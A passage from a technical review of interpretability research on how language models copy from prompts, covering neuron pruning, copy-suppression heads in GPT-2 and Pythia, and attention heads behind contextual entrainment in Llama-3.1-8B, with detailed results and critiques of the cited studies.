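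Ali and colleagues computed the scores on 300 of the vowel prompts. They set the weights of the highest-scoring 1 to 10 percent of neurons to zero, one layer at a time, and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on the other 100 prompts. In ten models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, they ended up removing 3 to 8 percent of the neurons in a single layer. This was 5 percent of the first layer in GPT-2 small and 3 percent of layer 19 in the 2022 model OPT-2.7B.

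In five of the ten models, the chosen neurons are in the first layer. An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so neurons this early cannot be responding to an induction head's output and can only change the input to later layers. They differ from the false induction heads in GPT-J, which are in the late layers, and from repetition neurons, which researchers identify by their activity when a model starts to loop.

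### Accuracy after pruning

The main tests cover 18 tasks, such as changing a letter to uppercase, forming plurals, finding antonyms and naming capitals. For every task, Ali and colleagues used the neurons they had found through vowel counting. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four tasks involving plurals and verb forms.

| Model | One demonstration: intact | One demonstration: pruned | Four demonstrations: intact | Four demonstrations: pruned |
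|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 16 | 25 | 37 | 47 |
| Bloom-560M (2022) | 35 | 42 | 50 | 59 |
| OPT-1.3B (2022) | 21 | 24 | 50 | 59 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 68 | 73 | 89 | 90 |

Some individual gains were much larger. With two demonstrations, OPT-1.3B went from 24 to 83 percent on changing letters to lowercase, and GPT-2 small went from 17 to 55 percent on naming the next letter of the alphabet. The models evidently had most of the ability these tasks require before the pruning. On naming capital cities, GPT-2 small scored the same before and after pruning, at 11 percent with one demonstration and 25 percent with four. It may not have learned most of the capitals, in which case reducing copying cannot help.

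Pruning also reduced copying errors. In three small models, these made up most of the errors on lowercase letters, plurals and "-ing" forms, and the total number of errors fell too. Copying was a smaller problem for Llama-3-8B on a test that asks how many objects a sentence mentions, where copies fell from 10 to 4 percent of all errors with one demonstration and from 24 to 15 percent with four.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only slightly for most models, usually by less than 2 percent. In Llama-3-8B it rose by 12 percent, which is a lot for a gain of one point in accuracy with four demonstrations. However, that model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

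### Are they copying neurons in general?

The gains from pruning carry over from vowel counting to other tasks, which is good evidence that the pruned neurons are not specific to vowels. Practice with vowels doesn't explain the gains, because when Ali and colleagues trained models on vowel counting instead of pruning them, accuracy on the word tasks stayed flat or fell slightly.

They also repeated the search with two tasks other than vowel counting: antonyms and matching people to languages. With four demonstrations, the neurons found this way raised GPT-2 small from 36 percent to 42 and 43 percent on the same word tasks. But they do not report how many neurons the searches have in common, and a large overlap would be the most direct evidence for a general set of copying neurons.

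The comparison with random neurons mostly supports the method. On antonyms with one demonstration, removing the selected neurons raised GPT-2 small's accuracy from 6 to 19 percent, while removing random ones raised it only to 8 percent. But on uppercase letters, removing random neurons raised accuracy from 24 to 34 percent, and removing the selected ones raised it to 53 percent. Part of the gain from removing the selected neurons may therefore come from disrupting the network, regardless of which neurons are removed.

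Another control selected neurons that support whatever answer the model finds most probable, without comparing it to the correct one. Ali and colleagues conclude that the comparison is essential. The antonym results support this for OPT-350M, where the control did not help. In GPT-2 small, the control worked almost as well as the original method, reaching 17 percent instead of 19 with one demonstration and 29 percent either way with two.

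Pruning the neurons did little or no harm to tasks that require copying, which suggests they are not necessary for copying in general. An instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 model still found requested facts in long texts, with its average score falling only from 98.4 to 98.2 percent, and the original Llama-7B got slightly better at tests of exact copying. In Llama-3, the contribution of the strongest induction heads rose slightly, from 0.162 to 0.171 on an attribution score. But the weakest heads scored 0.145, so this measure hardly separates the two groups. The name "copying neurons" is therefore misleading, because the neurons seem to affect whether a model falls back on a demonstration's answer, not whether it can copy.

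### A shift in label preferences

Pruning might also help by changing which answers a model prefers regardless of the question. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) distinguishes copy bias from a preference for the most frequent label in the prompt, the most recent label, or generally common words. In film-review classification, a model that favors "positive" could improve simply because pruning weakens that preference.

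Ali and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. With two demonstrations, balancing the labels raised accuracy from 87.3 to 88.1 percent, and pruning brought it to 89.8. With four or six demonstrations, pruning was only 0.2 points better than balancing. This is weak evidence. Balancing the labels does not remove any preference the model has for the most recent label, and when both labels are in the prompt, choosing the wrong one always counts as a copying error.

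Tasks with open-ended answers are more informative. A model has no general bias toward "cats" over "houses", so a better balance between two labels cannot explain the gains on plurals. A general tendency to avoid repeating answers from the prompt could explain them, because the correct plural is almost never among those answers. Tuning would even encourage this tendency, since the answer to a vowel prompt never appears in the prompt's demonstrations.

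The results for continents and religions count somewhat against this explanation. These tasks have few possible answers, so the right one is often already in the prompt, and a model that avoided repeating answers would do worse. Bloom-560M lost 2 to 3 points on both tasks with three or four demonstrations, but GPT-2 small gained on both, and OPT-1.3B was stable or slightly better. Ali and colleagues did not compare pruning with lowering the probability of every answer already shown, a comparison that would have separated the two explanations more clearly.

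They tested whether pruning improves the model's representation of the task, using Hendel and colleagues' task vectors. These resemble function vectors, but each one is the whole residual stream at a single layer, taken at the end of a few-shot prompt.

In OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M, task vectors from the pruned model gave higher accuracy on plurals and capitals than vectors from the intact model. A weaker tendency to repeat answers doesn't easily explain this, because these vectors are inserted into prompts that have no demonstrations to repeat answers from. But a vector might still contain traces of a particular answer, such as "Athens", along with the information that the task is to name capitals. Pruning might then remove those traces without improving the information about the task.

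### Classification by copying

Copying a demonstration's answer is also a normal way for models to reach the right answer. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) argue that models classify texts mainly by finding similar demonstrations and copying their labels. They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, usually with four demonstrations.

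When a prompt contains film reviews that each end with "sentiment:" and a label, the model first gathers a summary of each review at the colon. Attention heads then copy this summary to the label that follows, so the position of "positive" also contains information about the review. At the last colon, induction heads compare the new review with these combined representations and copy the labels of the matching reviews. This is the same induction circuit, except that it matches similar texts instead of identical tokens.

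The heads that attach reviews to labels work almost identically when a label is wrong. The matching can also go wrong. In Llama-3-70B, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to the labels did not focus on the correct ones. Cho and colleagues infer that most heads copy labels almost at random, which favors whichever label is most frequent in the prompt. If so, a preference for frequent labels comes from copying, and a change in label preferences is not really a rival explanation for the effect of pruning.

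Researchers tested whether Llama-3-8B copies labels from demonstrations by cutting some of its attention connections. The model classified 68.6 percent of texts correctly with four demonstrations and 50.7 percent with none. Cutting the connections from the labels to the last colon in the prompt reduced accuracy with demonstrations to 58.3 percent, while cutting the same number of random connections made almost no difference. This suggests that demonstrations help partly because the model copies their labels, but that they still help without this copying.

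Cho and colleagues attribute the rest to bypass routes. The model can get an answer directly from its summary of the new review, and demonstrations improve that summary. At the last colon, the model can also use information from earlier colons, where it has already begun to predict the labels that follow. Cutting the connections between colons reduced performance by at most 1.6 points, so this second route seems minor.

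Cutting the connections that build the summaries of the demonstrations reduced accuracy the most, to about 38 percent. This was well below the accuracy without demonstrations, possibly because the model could still copy labels but no longer had a good basis for choosing among them.

Cho and colleagues also found that when no demonstration has the correct label, induction heads make predictions worse, although the demonstrations can still help in other ways. The vowel prompts never include a demonstration with the correct answer. Cho and colleagues studied only classification, but if a similar circuit operates on "Octopus", it can copy only 2 or 5. When the task is to classify a review and the demonstrations include both labels, the same circuit can find the right answer.

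## Copying when the heads that restrain it fall short

Induction heads raise the score of text from the prompt, but models also contain attention heads that lower it. If these heads do too little, a model can wrongly repeat a word even when its copying heads are no stronger than usual. Most of the detailed evidence comes from early work on small GPT-2 and Pythia models, and some of it has not carried over to larger models.

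### A head that suppresses copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such head in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7, counting from zero). For example, when the text so far is "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers raise the logit of "love", which has just appeared. L10H7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

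The query of L10H7 depends on what the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head's query encodes the current token. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" contains the provisional prediction "love", which matches the key at the earlier "love". If the earlier layers had predicted something else, the query would have had no match.

The head's weights support this account. For 95.7 percent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a prediction of the token matches the same token in the prompt better than it matches any other token. For 84.7 percent, the token is among the ten whose logits fall most when the head attends to it.

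To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. In this reduced form, it could only lower the logits of tokens it attended to, and only if they were among the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point. The researchers then compared the model's predictions on web text with those of the intact model:

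share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the reduced head) / (change in predictions with the head's direct effect replaced by its average)

The reduced head reproduced 76.9 percent of the full head's direct effect on predictions. If removing that effect changes the predictions by 100 units, using the reduced head instead changes them by about 23. For the 1 percent of predictions where the head matters most, the reduced head reproduced 88.1 percent of the effect. The account does not cover when the head becomes active or how strongly.

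Suppression improves prediction only if the model is too confident in the copied word. As an invented example, suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 0.60 and the head lowers its logit by 1. The probability of "love" drops to 0.36, and every other word becomes about 1.6 times as likely. The training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word) falls by 0.48 if that word is not "love" and rises by 0.52 if it is. The head therefore lowers the average loss if "love" is correct less than 48 percent of the time, compared with the 60 percent the model predicted. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident.

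The same behavior is a disadvantage when the copied word is correct. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small produces it mainly through three mover heads, which copy the word they attend to. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, lower the score of "Mary", though usually not by enough to change the answer.

Suppressing heads also affect how to read ablation experiments. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three mover heads, later heads made up for some of the damage. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of this compensation, because they suppressed less when there was less copying to suppress. Removing a copying head can therefore appear to have a smaller effect than it would if the suppressing heads kept working as before.

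### Copying develops before suppression

McDougall and colleagues could not say why such heads form. They suggested that the heads might reduce overconfidence in general or correct crude copying by earlier heads, and proposed looking at models partway through training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression*, using the Mary and John task on three Pythia models from 2023 with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

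For a time early in training, all three models preferred "John", the repeated name. After 2,000 training steps, the smallest model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7 percent of the time, well below chance, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. In nine other training runs of a model this size, accuracy also fell below chance and reached an average low of 27.7 percent.

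At this low point, Dahiya and Blondin found 21 heads in the smallest model that favored the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit margin of the correct name by 0.80. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at the first "John", the heads' contribution shifted toward the new name, which is good evidence that they copy a name and do not just happen to favor the wrong answer.

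The fully trained model has a head that attends strongly to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. When accuracy was lowest, this head put less than 1 percent of its attention there. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, it put 85 percent there.

Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the weights of this one head from the fully trained model into the early model, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose from 31.7 to 68.7 percent in the smallest model, and reached 89.3 and 81.0 percent in the other two. The copying heads' weights stayed the same, which shows that a lack of restraint can cause copying errors. The transplant closed only 35 to 68 percent of the gap in the logit margin between the early and final models, so other changes during training also matter.

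Two GPT-2 models from separate training runs show a similar order, with copying before suppression. Their later suppressing heads had almost no effect at step 1,500, when information about the repeated name was already doing harm. This fits the idea that suppression develops as a correction for copying, but Dahiya and Blondin note that they have not shown why copying comes first. A toy model in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) is a partial counterexample. Its suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it can't respond to that head's output. The suppressing head also makes the model slightly more confident, so suppression probably has uses other than correcting an earlier head's mistake.

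### Choosing among three colors

Restraint can also fail in a fully trained model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 medium, a larger model from 2019, a task in which it had to copy one word and ignore two similar ones. Each prompt began with a worked example about other objects, then described, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the color of the pencil. The model always answered with one of the three colors in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

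The model solves the task in stages. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "pencil", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Other heads then move information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, where mover heads attend to the three colors and copy the one that gets the most attention. When the researchers stopped the heads in the middle stage from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the level of guessing.

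GPT-2 medium is almost always right on the Mary and John task, and 25 of the 32 most important heads for the two tasks are the same. In the Mary and John task, however, detecting the repeated "John" activates three inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from that name. Another head, 19.1 (layer 19, head 1), lowers the name's score directly.

In the color task, the inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the worked example, instead of singling out the wrong colors. Replacing their outputs even improved the logit margin slightly. Head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and typically puts less than 5 percent of its attention on the colors.

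Merullo and colleagues supplied the missing restraint by making these four heads attend equally to the two wrong colors.

| Heads directed to the wrong colors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new errors, but the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it to the wrong colors comes close to giving the model the answer. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because they work mainly through other heads. With the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the right one. GPT-2 medium evidently has the parts it needs to restrain copying here, but they do not receive the right information.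 Merullo and colleagues suspect, though they did not test it, that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late, since the heads that collect it are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

Other errors occur because the copying itself is too strong. Head 19.15, one of the mover heads, copies "brown" too readily whenever it is among the three colors, and sometimes even when it appears only in the worked example. "Orange" has a similar but weaker effect. This head causes a large share of the model's mistakes. Since the intervention brought accuracy to 93.7 percent, better restraint probably corrected many of them as well.

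### A false statement against a known fact

In both tasks so far, the right answer is in the prompt, but on the prompts that say Google developed the iPhone, the model has to recall "Apple" from its training. Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, where the false word pulls ahead in the later layers, the attention blocks contribute more to its lead than the feed-forward blocks do.

A few heads account for much of the attention blocks' effect. L9H6 and L9H9, for example, contribute 65 percent of layer 9's push toward the false word. L10H7 and L11H10, the two suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues had studied, supply about 70 percent of all the push in the other direction. They lower the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple".

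These heads are normally too weak to change the outcome. Removing both only reduces the share of true answers from about 4 percent to 0.65 percent. Ortu and colleagues strengthened the heads by making each one's attention from the end of the prompt to the false word five times as large. This raised the share of true answers to 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30 to 50 percent.

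In GPT-2 small, this means changing two of 33,264 attention values. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the change with random heads from the same layers, and the model mostly kept giving the false word. Although only two values change, the change to each is large. It comes after the model has computed its attention shares, so a head that puts half its attention on "Google" then acts as if it put 250 percent there, which no head could do on its own. The experiment shows that more suppression would be enough to change many answers, but not that the model could have produced that much by itself.

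The 50 percent also overstates how much recall improved. In 62 percent of GPT-2 small's prompts, the true answer is part of the subject, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues found that, with the attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the true word in 71 percent of these cases but only 23 percent of the others. In 45 percent of the others, it gave neither the true word nor the false one. When the heads suppress "Google", the model may often copy a different word from the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues likewise found that the original intervention made the true word win more often than the false one in only three subject areas, all related to vehicles or technology. Recall seems to play a larger part in Pythia-6.9B, where boosting the heads raised true answers from about 30 percent to 40 percent when the subject contained no hint of the answer.

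The two heads that Ortu and colleagues describe as supporting the factual answer suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true, as McDougall and colleagues' account of L10H7 would predict. Campregher and colleagues tested this by making the first statement in the prompt true, so that it said Apple developed the iPhone, and then strengthening the heads. GPT-2 small's correct answers fell below 90 percent with a multiplier of five and below 70 percent with a multiplier of ten. If the heads suppressed only false claims, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy.

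### The word "Redefine"

If GPT-2 small answers "Google" only because "Redefine" tells it to, the suppressing heads have not fallen short.

Dotsinski and colleagues ran tests with other opening words and with questions, using only facts that the model knows. These tests also show how often the model's answer changes. The table gives the percentage of true answers, excluding answers that were neither the true nor the false word.

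| Prompt | Unmodified model | Two suppressing heads boosted |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", sentence repeated | 5.0 | 46 |
| "Review", sentence repeated | 1.9 | 31 |
| "Fact Check", sentence repeated | 3.4 | 32 |
| "Assess", sentence repeated | 6.4 | 49 |
| "Redefine", followed by a question | 49.8 | 94 |

The opening word makes little difference to the unmodified model. The study's abstract reports a lower score for the false word with other openings, but false answers became more common with some of them and less common with others. "Fact Check" hardly implies that what follows is true, yet it led to slightly more false answers than "Redefine". With the question format, which kept "Redefine", true answers reached about half, though the comparison isn't exact because the question prompts are a somewhat different set. The 94 percent figure for the boosted model leaves out about 1,400 of these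 4,329 prompts, for which the model gave neither word. Counting those as failures reduces it to 64 percent.

Campregher and colleagues got a similar result without using questions. When the first sentence took the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and the second kept its usual form, GPT-2 small gave 2,186 true answers in 10,000. It gave 412 when both sentences had the usual form and 45 when both had the "Consider" form. The claim is the same in all three cases, so the matching wording must strengthen the copying.

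The word "Redefine" therefore explains little of GPT-2 small's behavior. It could matter more for models trained to follow instructions, which neither Dotsinski and colleagues nor Ortu and colleagues tested.

### Do heads have fixed roles?

There is good evidence that small models contain heads that suppress copying. McDougall and colleagues found them in GPT-2 medium as well, and found weaker versions in Pythia models. The claim that all the important heads fall into two fixed groups, one that copies and one that restrains copying, has held up less well.

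In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, Dotsinski and colleagues found a single head that strongly favored the false word and several that weakly favored the true one. Switching off the first head or boosting the two strongest of the others raised true answers only from 15 to at most 22 percent. Restraint may be spread over more heads in this model. The method may also have missed the relevant heads, since the logit lens can be unreliable and about half of each word's score appeared only in the last layer.

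In Pythia-6.9B, the effect of some heads reverses depending on the subject. Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 favors the false word when the answer is a place but the true word when it is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so looking only at averages would hide these effects. The most influential heads in GPT-2 small vary in strength from one subject to another, but their effects do not reverse.

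A head's effect can also depend on how the prompt presents a false claim. Researchers sometimes divide heads into "context heads", which favor information from the prompt, and "memory heads", which favor what the model learned in training. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that half of the strongest context heads had the opposite effect when the false claim came in a coherent text instead of as a simple substitution. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that changing a single head may not reliably make a model favor either source, and notes that the combined effect of several changes is not always the sum of their separate effects.

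Some of the restraint may not need separate heads. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) finds that induction heads in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, are themselves selective about repeated items, and attend to them most when the word order matches an earlier phrase. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies entropy neurons, which are outside the attention heads, and describes how models regulate copying during induction as still poorly understood. So "copying" and "restraining" are best taken as descriptions of what a head does on a particular kind of prompt. L10H7 is unusual because its role has held up across ordinary web text.

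Stronger restraint would not always help, because models also make the opposite error of ignoring a prompt they should follow. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites evidence that this error can occur when copying heads lose track of the relevant text or when feed-forward blocks overwrite it with what the model learned in training. In the paper's own tests, four of five models followed a context that contradicted their training in 94 to 100 percent of cases, provided that the prompt did not also bring up what they had learned. Following the context is right if it is an up-to-date document and the model's knowledge is old, but not if the context is wrong.

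## Echoing irrelevant text from the prompt

Irrelevant text in a prompt can cause a language model to answer incorrectly. In 2023, Shi, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant information to grade-school math problems and found that language models then failed on problems they could otherwise solve. This effect, which they called distraction, matters for systems that search documents and add the results to the prompt, because some of those results will be irrelevant.

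Shi and colleagues did not examine what causes distraction inside a model. Niu and colleagues investigated a possible cause, contextual entrainment, in which a model becomes more likely to produce a word just because it appeared in the prompt.

They built prompts from a dataset of facts, using 15 relations such as countries and their capitals or fruits and their colors. Each prompt has a context and a query. For the query "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", a related context is "On the inside, bananas are white", where "white" is the distractor. An irrelevant context is "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", where the distractor is "Ottawa". A random context is a single word, such as "Promotion", which is itself the distractor. The table shows how much the context raised the distractor's logit on average.

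| Model | Related context | Irrelevant context | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (2019) | 3.23 | 4.59 | 1.44 |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 4.10 | 3.05 | 1.89 |
| Llama-2-13B (2023) | 3.63 | 3.84 | 3.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 4.08 | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 3.43 | 4.58 | 4.33 |

All of these increases are statistically significant. The random words are the clearest evidence, because nothing about mangoes makes "Promotion" a sensible answer.

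The effect is usually too small to change the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of a random word rose only from 0.03 to 0.35 percent, and that of a related distractor rose from 0.5 to 3 percent. The correct answer had an average probability of 34 to 47 percent with any of these contexts.

Related contexts even raised the correct answer's average probability in Llama-3.1-8B, from 39 to 47 percent, perhaps because they show what kind of answer the query calls for. When the prompt is just "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model's top answers include "love" and "football", but when a sentence about the main language of Russia comes first, they include "Spanish".

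Irrelevant contexts lowered the correct answer's average probability by 3 percentage points, and random words lowered it by 5. But for questions about languages, irrelevant facts helped as much as related ones, raising the probability from 23 to 56 percent, while a random word lowered it to 18 percent. Irrelevant facts may help simply by indicating that the text is a list of plain facts. Researchers often call a text irrelevant if it does not contain the answer, but such texts can either raise or lower the correct answer's probability.

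False statements had the strongest effect. "Japan is in Africa", placed before a question about Greece, raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". Niu and colleagues see this as a sign that models are vulnerable to misinformation. However, the task does not test the model on where Japan is, so the result does not show that the model accepted the false claim. It is also unclear why a false statement about one country should influence a question about another more than a true statement does.

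### How this differs from induction

With "Promotion" in front of the question about mangoes, no earlier text recurs, so an induction head has nothing to match. Niu and colleagues give this as one reason to treat contextual entrainment as separate from induction. Their other reason is that the meaning of the context affects the size of the increase, as the false statements show, whereas induction depends little on meaning. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026), which extends the idea of entrainment to models that also process images, makes the same distinction.

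Both reasons concern the model's output, so the same heads could still contribute to both effects. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of random words as consistent with induction circuits. Induction probably also adds to the effect of related contexts, because some of them end with the same words as the query, such as "is in the country of".

### Searching for a set of heads

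Attention heads can compensate for one another, so Niu and colleagues searched for a set of heads to switch off together. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which is too many to try every combination.

Instead, they gave each head a switch, called a mask, and trained the switches while leaving the model unchanged. Each head has an adjustable number that sets its probability of being off. At every training step, the search draws an on or off state for each head and runs the model with the chosen heads set to zero. An on/off switch has no slope that training could follow, so when the search updates the numbers, it treats each switch as if it could move gradually. In words, it minimizes this quantity:

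loss = (logit of distractor − logit of correct answer) + λ × (average probability that a head is off)

The first part shrinks as the correct answer's margin grows. The second part is a sparsity penalty, which discourages switching off heads that make little difference. With λ = 1 and 1,024 heads, switching off one more head adds only about 0.001 to the penalty, so even a tiny improvement in the margin outweighs it. Niu and colleagues partly made up for this weak penalty by also considering the number of heads when they chose which stage of the search to keep.

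They ran a separate search for each relation and tested the result on prompts not used in the search. For countries and their capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5 percent of the total. The table shows average logits for this relation and the distractor's average rank among all tokens.

| | Correct answer | Distractor | Logit margin | Rank of distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model, no distractor in prompt | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
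| Intact model, distractor in prompt | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
| 36 heads off, no distractor in prompt | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| 36 heads off, distractor in prompt | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

The context raises the distractor's logit by 4.24 in the intact model but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads turned off, so the ablation removes nearly all of the entrainment.

If the ablation did nothing else, the margin would return to about 10.76. Instead it rises to 13.20, which is 2.44 above the intact model's margin without a distractor. Of this excess, 0.86 is unrelated to the context, because switching off the heads widens the margin by that much even without a distractor in the prompt. The remaining 1.58 arises because a sentence about another country's capital still helps the correct answer but hardly helps the distractor anymore.

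Removing the 36 heads makes other capitals less likely in general, so the heads must do more than echo the context. The search could select such heads because it rewarded any increase in the margin, rather than closeness to 10.76. A large margin after ablation therefore does not mean that the heads caused an equally large amount of distraction.

The correct answer also ranked first in all four conditions, so for capitals the ablation had no errors to correct and only changed the correct answer's margin. Other relations left more room for errors. With a distractor in the prompt, the average margin was only 0.97 for the inside colors of fruits and 1.07 for the constellations of stars. Switching off the heads for those relations raised the margins to 11.16 and 8.87.

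One example suggests that the heads pass on associations as well as words from the prompt. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the model had to name the capital of Nigeria. Its second choice was "Berlin", which is not in the prompt, so the model must have recalled it from the mention of Germany. Its fourth choice was "Moscow". With the 36 heads turned off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd place and "Moscow" to 68th.

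### What the ablation costs

Niu and colleagues tested the model without its 36 capital-city heads on other tasks, using prompts without distractors. For spelling correction and English-to-French translation with one to five demonstrations, they report accuracy losses of 0.2 to 3 percent, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top 3 or top 10 tokens. Accuracy on two-digit addition stayed at 100 percent by both measures.

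The results for factual questions are harder to interpret. The ablated model's top-3 and top-10 scores are identical for all 15 relations, which is unlikely enough that it may be a reporting error. If only the model's first choice counts, accuracy fell from 72 to 54.5 percent for naming a landmark's country but rose from 37 to 60.3 percent for naming a country's language. Niu and colleagues disregard these first-choice scores because some questions have several good answers (an apple can be red or green). That is a good reason to ignore the scores for colors, but a weaker one for landmarks, since most landmarks are in only one country.

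### Separate heads for each relation?

The searches selected between 30 and 110 heads, depending on the relation, and no two searches selected the same set. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a relation.

Some of the paper's own data count against the claim that each relation has its own heads. Five runs of the capital-city search selected 60 to 96 heads each, and any two runs shared 32 to 55 percent of the heads that either had selected. For instance, two runs with 96 and 60 heads had about 43 in common. This overlap is far more than the 3 to 5 percent expected by chance, but repeated searches on one relation still differ so much that differences between relations are weak evidence for the claim.

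Switching off the capital-city heads also widened the margin for all 14 other relations, though often by less than switching off the heads selected for each relation. For countries' largest cities, the margin rose from 8.68 to 13.27, close to the 13.35 reached by switching off that relation's own heads. For company headquarters, it rose from 3.94 to only 6.81, compared with 14.68 for that relation's own heads.

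Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied this directly, also in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 19 relations from four families: associations such as countries and capitals, attributes such as color, parts and wholes, and categories such as "a sparrow is a kind of bird". A typical prompt is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They ran one search for each relation and one on a mixture of all 19, and took the 80 highest-ranked heads from each search.

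To compare relations that differ in how strongly they distract the model, they calculated a normalized recovery:

recovery = (margin after ablation − margin before ablation, both with the distractor) / (margin without the distractor − margin with it, both in the intact model)

A value of 0 means the ablation did not help, and 1 means it restored exactly the margin lost to the distractor. With the average margins for capitals in the earlier table, the distractor lowers the margin by 10.76 − 7.69 = 3.07 and the ablation raises it by 13.20 − 7.69 = 5.51, so the recovery would be 5.51 / 3.07 = 1.79. As in this example, a value above 1 means the ablation raised the margin above its level without the distractor.

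The measure would be meaningless for distractors that have almost no effect, because its denominator would be close to zero. Zheng and Shi therefore kept only prompts where the model favored the right answer without the distractor and the distractor lowered the margin by at least 0.5. This left 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts, so the results don't cover the quarter of cases where the distractor had little effect or the model was already wrong.

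| Heads set to zero | 20 heads | 40 heads | 80 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared set, from the search on all relations | 0.207 | 0.724 | 1.464 |
| Relation-specific sets | 0.301 | 0.654 | 1.404 |
| Heads that relation-specific searches found most often | 0.364 | 0.639 | 1.350 |
| Heads that relation-specific searches rarely found | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.082 |

Removing the shared set of 80 heads reduces the distraction slightly more than removing sets selected for individual relations. Removing heads found in many of the relation-specific searches works almost as well, while removing heads that were rarely found has little effect. Removing 80 random heads makes the distraction slightly worse, with a recovery of −0.091.

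Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of the 80 shared heads appear in at least one relation-specific set. About 63 would have appeared if each of the 19 searches had picked 80 of the 1,024 heads at random, so the average overlap is better evidence. A relation-specific set had 33 heads in common with the shared set on average, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

With only 20 heads, the recovery of the shared set drops to 0.207. One reason may be that the remaining heads can still deliver the distractor. The ranking also comes from a search that switched off many heads together, so its first 20 are not necessarily the best set of 20. Either way, the effect is less concentrated than that of the five GPT-J heads that promote wrong labels, since 80 heads are nearly 8 percent of the model's heads.

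The effect depends partly on the relation. Heads selected for one relation widened the margin by an average of 4.72 on that relation, 3.16 on others in the same family and 2.80 on relations from other families. A set combining 40 shared heads with 20 for the family and 20 for the relation did best, with a recovery of 1.550. Niu and colleagues were right that the relation matters, but a large part of what they found for each relation was probably a set of heads that works for many relations.

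### Side effects and limits

Removing the shared heads also harmed factual recall less than removing a relation-specific set. On factual questions without a distractor, the intact model had the right answer among its top three tokens 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent without the shared heads and an average of 78.5 percent without a relation-specific set. Removing the 80 heads selected for capitals lowered the overall figure to 72.2 percent and the figure for questions about constellations from 85.6 to 41.7 percent. A search on a single relation may pick up heads that the model needs for recalling facts, whereas a search on many relations tends to select heads whose removal reduces distraction in all of them.

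Removing the shared heads did not affect the model's performance on simple spelling and translation tasks. In a harder test, the model had to learn made-up pairings from the prompt. Removing the heads did not change how often its first choice was right, but the share of prompts with the right answer in its top ten choices fell from 66.9 to 61.0 percent. The heads may therefore help a little when the model has to use new information from the prompt.

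As a gentler alternative to zeroing, Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the end of the prompt with those from the same query without the distractor. In 100 test prompts, this recovered 60.4 percent of the lost margin, while doing the same to rarely found heads recovered 6.5 percent. This confirms that the shared heads carry information about the distractor. It also suggests that zeroing the heads causes part of the overshoot, although the comparison isn't exact because the zeroing applied to every position in the prompt.

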